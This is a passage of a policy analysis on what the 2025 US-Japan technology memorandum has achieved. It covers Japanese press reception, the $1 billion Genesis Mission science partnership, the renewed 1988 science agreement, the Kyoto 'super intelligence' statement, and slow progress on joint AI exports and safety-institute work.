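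The chip factories come closer, and Akazawa said they would help the two countries "secure a competitive advantage in the age of artificial intelligence", according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). But the memorandum refers to "leading-edge" semiconductor technologies, and the Malta factories will make chips with older, mature processes. Such chips go into cars, industrial machines, phones and, in supporting roles, data centres, but they are not the advanced processors that train and run large AI models. GlobalFoundries is also speeding up work on chips that send data as light, which matters more for AI, but it is using $955 million of American subsidies for this and for advanced packaging, not Japanese money.

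The projects overlap most clearly with the memorandum on supply chains. The memorandum aims to make the supply chain for AI more resilient, and a new US source of ordinary chips does that to some extent. The diamond project could help too, since chipmakers use synthetic diamonds to process parts and China has about 90% of the market. None of the projects does much for the memorandum's other AI aims, such as joint research, common guidelines or AI exports to other countries. The later $1 billion science partnership is closer to the research aim, but that is separate money.

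### How Japan received the memorandum

Japanese newspapers presented the memorandum mainly as a response to China. The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, reported details of the draft three days before the signing and described it as an effort to counter China's growing influence in advanced technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *US, Japan to Sign Memorandum on Seven Fields Including AI*. Jiji described it similarly on the day of the signing. The Nikkei, the leading business newspaper, cited concerns about data protection and accuracy in Chinese AI. Its English-language magazine, Nikkei Asia, emphasized exports of AI and 6G to developing countries where China is expanding, according to Report's *Japan, US to sign cooperation deal on AI, 6G* (2025).

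This reading fits the clauses on exports and protection measures, although the signed text does not name China. Before the signing, Asia Business Daily wrote that the two countries would explore cooperation on advanced chips for AI-powered weapons, but the memorandum does not mention weapons.

These news reports did not assess whether the memorandum was good for Japan. Most of the Japanese comment that reached foreign readers was about the summit or the investment pledge. The Asahi Shimbun, for instance, reported before the summit on the separate trade document the leaders were preparing to sign. Opposition parties, business federations and more critical newspapers may well have discussed the technology deal in Japan, but it was not a prominent dispute in foreign coverage.

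The Yomiuri's editorial the day after the signing, *Japan-U.S. Summit* (2025), approved of the summit, arguing that it was significant to show the world a stable alliance while the United States was turning inward. It cited critical minerals and shipbuilding as examples of wider cooperation. In a joint statement of 11 December 2025, the two governments grouped the technology memorandum with the minerals and shipbuilding documents, crediting them together with adding momentum to their cooperation.

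### How Japan received the pledge

The pledge was much more controversial. Jiji reported "unrelenting criticism" of the size of the sums going to a foreign country. The United States has the final say on the projects, but if one failed, JBIC and NEXI, and ultimately Japanese taxpayers, would bear the losses. Trump's claim that the United States would take 90% of the profits also caused unease, and the Japanese government had to explain that the split would reflect each side's contribution and risk.

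Supporters argue that Japan gets more than a lower tariff. Akazawa said that Japan could improve its own technology and strengthen its economy by taking part, and Jiji noted that the diamond project would also reduce dependence on China. Lutnick assured Japanese companies in October 2025 that the investments carried "virtually no risk", which is hard to accept for reactors and chip factories that will take years to build. JBIC's legal duty to make sure it recovers its money may be a better safeguard, because it gives Japanese officials a reason to resist weak projects even under the threat of tariffs.

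Suzuki Kazuto, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, told Jiji that the investments were "effective as a deterrent to China", but that the choice of the first six projects had been "quite hasty". He wanted Japan to be able to adjust the pace. A Japanese government official said people could question the point of the investments if Trump, who was easing tensions with China, bypassed Japan to build closer ties with Beijing.

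## What has been done under the deal since it was signed?

Within a year of the signing, the United States and Japan had planned $1 billion of joint research, launched eleven research teams and extended their binding science agreement indefinitely. Cole Donovan, the former OSTP official, had warned McKenzie that tangible outcomes could take years. He may still be right about research results, because the teams only started work in 2026, but he was too pessimistic about how fast the governments could organise the work. It is doubtful how much of this progress resulted from the memorandum.

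### The first science agreements

On 26 January 2026, the US Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry (文部科学省) signed a statement of intent covering scientific discovery with AI, high-performance computing and quantum technology. The date comes from the ministry's slides for an expert committee, *日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026). The White House listed the statement among the results of Prime Minister Takaichi's visit to Washington on 19 March, although it was signed nearly two months earlier.

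The same White House list includes a memorandum between Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, RIKEN, Fujitsu and NVIDIA to speed up work on new computer designs. The four would probably have signed something similar without the Technology Prosperity Deal, because they already had ties. Argonne and RIKEN had signed an agreement on AI for science in April 2024, and in August 2025 RIKEN chose Fujitsu and NVIDIA to help build the successor to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

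The White House did not attribute either agreement to the deal. In March, the only work it described as part of the deal was cooperation on biotechnology and drug supply chains.

### Japan joins the Genesis Mission

Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission on 4 June 2026, the largest step taken under the deal. Trump launched the programme on 24 November 2025, four weeks after the signing in Tokyo. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

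The partnership has eleven joint teams, drawn from twelve of the department's national laboratories, one of its other research facilities and twelve Japanese institutions. Their subjects are:

- biotechnology
- fusion energy
- particle and cosmic physics
- particle accelerators
- materials designed to have predictable properties
- computing that combines AI, semiconductors and quantum machines
- automated laboratories
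- advanced manufacturing
- forecasts of the water available for energy production
- edge and cloud computing
- AI for mathematics

Most of Japan's eleven subjects come from a list of 26 challenges that the department published in February 2026, but mathematics is not on that list. The American list also includes faster fission power and several projects on nuclear weapons, neither of which is among Japan's subjects.

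Early projects include automated laboratories, which RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and Japan's National Institute for Materials Science plan to develop with American partners. In these laboratories, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Other teams will work on accelerators, building on what the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* calls "decades of successful scientific cooperation."

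Researchers from each country are to use the other's computers on the same terms as local researchers. This could be the most useful part of the agreement for many scientists, since time on the largest machines is scarce and foreigners often have to wait behind domestic users. Sharing data is harder, and in June the two sides were still discussing how to handle and exchange important data, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美日簽署十億美元戰略夥伴關係 聯手推進AI與量子科技* (2026).

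The Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry each intend to invest $500 million of the $1 billion over five years, if they can secure the funds. The money would pay for both the research and the computers it needs. Japan's trade ministry also signed the June statement, but none of the $1 billion would come from it. Since the plan runs to about 2031, most of the money depends on budgets that neither legislature has passed and on the next US administration.

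The memorandum may have brought the Genesis Mission partnership forward by some months, but the partnership would probably have happened without it. The U.S. Department of Energy wrote that the partnership "builds on" the Technology Prosperity Deal, and OSTP, which signed the deal, took part in the months of talks. But the Japanese science ministry's history of the cooperation starts with the January statement and leaves out the memorandum. The criteria for later partners, as 商傳媒 reported them, include a strong alliance with the United States and shared scientific and democratic values, but not a technology deal. The Genesis Mission needed foreign partners with large computers and good laboratories, and Japan would have been a leading candidate.

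Darío Gil, the US under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, stressed that the agreement was more than a memorandum because hundreds of scientists would work together. By October the two governments reported that all eleven teams had started. They reported no discoveries, though any would have been surprising after four months.

### The 1988 agreement, now without an end date

On 2 October 2026 the two governments signed a protocol that extends their 1988 science and technology agreement indefinitely, so officials no longer have to negotiate a renewal every few years. The protocol also revises the intellectual property rules that help determine who owns and can license inventions from joint research. Questions about ownership and licensing will come up more often now that eleven new teams are at work.

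The previous extension expired in January 2026, and it is unclear what covered the about eight months before the new protocol. The governments may have agreed on a short extension or backdated the protocol. Either would fit the wording, since the governments extended the old agreement instead of writing a new one. A gap would probably have done little damage, because laboratories often have their own agreements, as Argonne and RIKEN do.

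Donovan was right that the two countries meant to continue the 1988 agreement, but they had already done so for 37 years before the memorandum. The memorandum more likely gave them a deadline, since they signed the protocol two days before their science ministers met to review progress under the deal.

### The Kyoto joint statement

That review took place in Kyoto on 4 October 2026. Kratsios again represented the United States. Japan sent Onoda's successor, Furukawa Toshiharu, a surgeon and lawyer who has sat in the upper house of parliament since 2007. Furukawa had been a minister for 17 days, so officials had probably drafted most of the joint statement before he arrived. He is also responsible for AI, digital policy and cyber security, so his role fits the memorandum's AI terms more closely than Onoda's did. The State Department published the statement the next day.

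The statement uses Washington's new term, "super intelligence" or SI, where the memorandum uses "AI". The "enhanced dialogue" on super intelligence that the two governments promise is therefore about AI in general, not systems that surpass humans. They also intend to work towards best practices for industry standards, and to promote trusted AI and light regulation across the Indo-Pacific. This adds little to what they signed in 2025 apart from a clearer regional focus.

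According to IANS, the United States reaffirmed a $20 million commitment from the 2025 summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, and Japan has said it intends to match it. The money appears to be meant to help other countries in the region adopt AI. The combined $40 million would be well under half of what the two governments announced for university AI partnerships in 2024.

The statement's most original idea is "physical SI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The plan is to combine Japanese robotics and data with American models. The two governments also plan exchanges, joint research programmes, joint challenges and a map of the supply chain.

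The division of labour makes sense. A language model can learn from text already on the internet, but a model that controls a robot arm also needs records of movement, force and touch, and far fewer of these are public. Japanese factories can produce them in large quantities. But these records can reveal how a company makes its products, so manufacturers may not want to give them to an American developer. They would presumably want a say in how the developer uses the data and a share in the resulting model. The published terms do not settle either point or name any company that would take part.

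The ministers met on the sidelines of the Science and Technology in Society Forum, an annual conference in Kyoto, where Kratsios also had business besides the Japanese deal. On the same day, Japan joined the United States and 15 other countries in endorsing the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which is separate from the technology deal. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), the declaration covers new ways to fund research, wider access to AI tools and computers, and support for young scientists. Kratsios also discussed follow-up to the Korean technology deal with South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

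### Drugs, networks, quantum technology, fusion and space

Outside AI, the clearest progress is on medicines. The memorandum listed no drugs, but the two countries have picked a set of essential active ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect, for a first supply chain analysis. This analysis is meant to inform plans to increase production. American and Japanese drug regulators have also set up a platform to share information on advanced manufacturing methods, and the countries' health research agencies are looking for joint projects.

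Progress on mobile networks is harder to see. The two countries are pursuing joint research on 6G and want to cooperate more on digital connections in the Indo-Pacific, which is close to what they said in 2025. On quantum technology, they again promise to secure supply chains and improve measurement standards. They also have a new plan to explore quantum sensors in health care. These sensors can detect very weak magnetic fields, including those of the heart and brain.

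Fusion researchers from both countries are working on JT-60SA, the Japanese machine that the memorandum names, and at DIII-D, a facility in San Diego. But the two governments had already announced a partnership on commercial fusion in April 2024.

The deal contributed even less to the space results. NASA launched the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope in August 2026, with optical parts from Japan and Japanese ground stations to receive its data, but engineers had been working on the telescope for years before the memorandum. Japan had also agreed in 2024, before the memorandum, to provide the pressurised Moon rover that the White House mentioned in March.

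### Money, working groups and restated intentions

The table sorts the main results by how far they have got, and estimates whether they depended on the memorandum.

| Kind of result | Result | Likely without the memorandum? |
|---|---|---|
| Money planned | $1 billion for the Genesis Mission partnership | Yes, perhaps later |
| | $20 million from each country for the APEC commitment | Yes for the American half, unclear for the Japanese half |
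| Bodies at work | Eleven joint research teams | Yes, perhaps later |
| | Drug regulators' information platform | Unclear |
| | Joint fusion research | Yes |
| Intentions restated or added | AI dialogue and industry standards | Yes, in some form |
| | Physical SI | Unclear |
| | 6G research and quantum supply chains | Yes |

The work on medicines is the strongest evidence that the memorandum has had an effect, since the White House credited the deal with this work in March. But in June 2024 the United States and Japan had already joined the European Union, India and South Korea in a coalition that planned to map drug supply chains. The memorandum probably gave American and Japanese officials a reason to continue with a smaller group.

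It may have had a similar effect elsewhere. The memorandum does not require any review, but the ministers who signed it will want results to show a year later. Agencies then have to report what they have done, and may finish a few things sooner as a result. But these reports also include work that was happening anyway, such as the space telescope.

### AI exports and the safety institutes

Two of the memorandum's more distinctive AI promises have had few visible results. Thirteen months after the White House promised coordinated AI exports, the two countries do not appear to have announced any joint export package, buyer or sale.

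A parallel agreement suggests that joint AI exports are still at an early stage. In June 2026 Japan backed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, in which the signatories say they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". This wording suggests that they did not yet have a package ready to sell. The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 is no more specific. Its signatories will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, according to the text in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Both agreements overlap with the Technology Prosperity Deal, but neither implements it.

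The slow start is not very surprising, since private companies have to put the packages together and an American cloud provider can already buy Japanese components without a government programme. Physical AI may offer a better reason for joint sales, because a Japanese robot that runs on an American model is a joint product from the start.

CAISI and Japan AISI do not appear to have published a joint test, measurement method or standard under the memorandum either. The closest is the February 2026 list of practices for automated evaluations, but it came from the international network, which is older than the memorandum. The Kyoto promise to work on industry standards overlaps with the institutes' partnership, but IANS's account of the Kyoto statement mentions neither institute. The institutes may well be exchanging methods in private, which would help their staff but not yet a company that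 wants one test for both markets.
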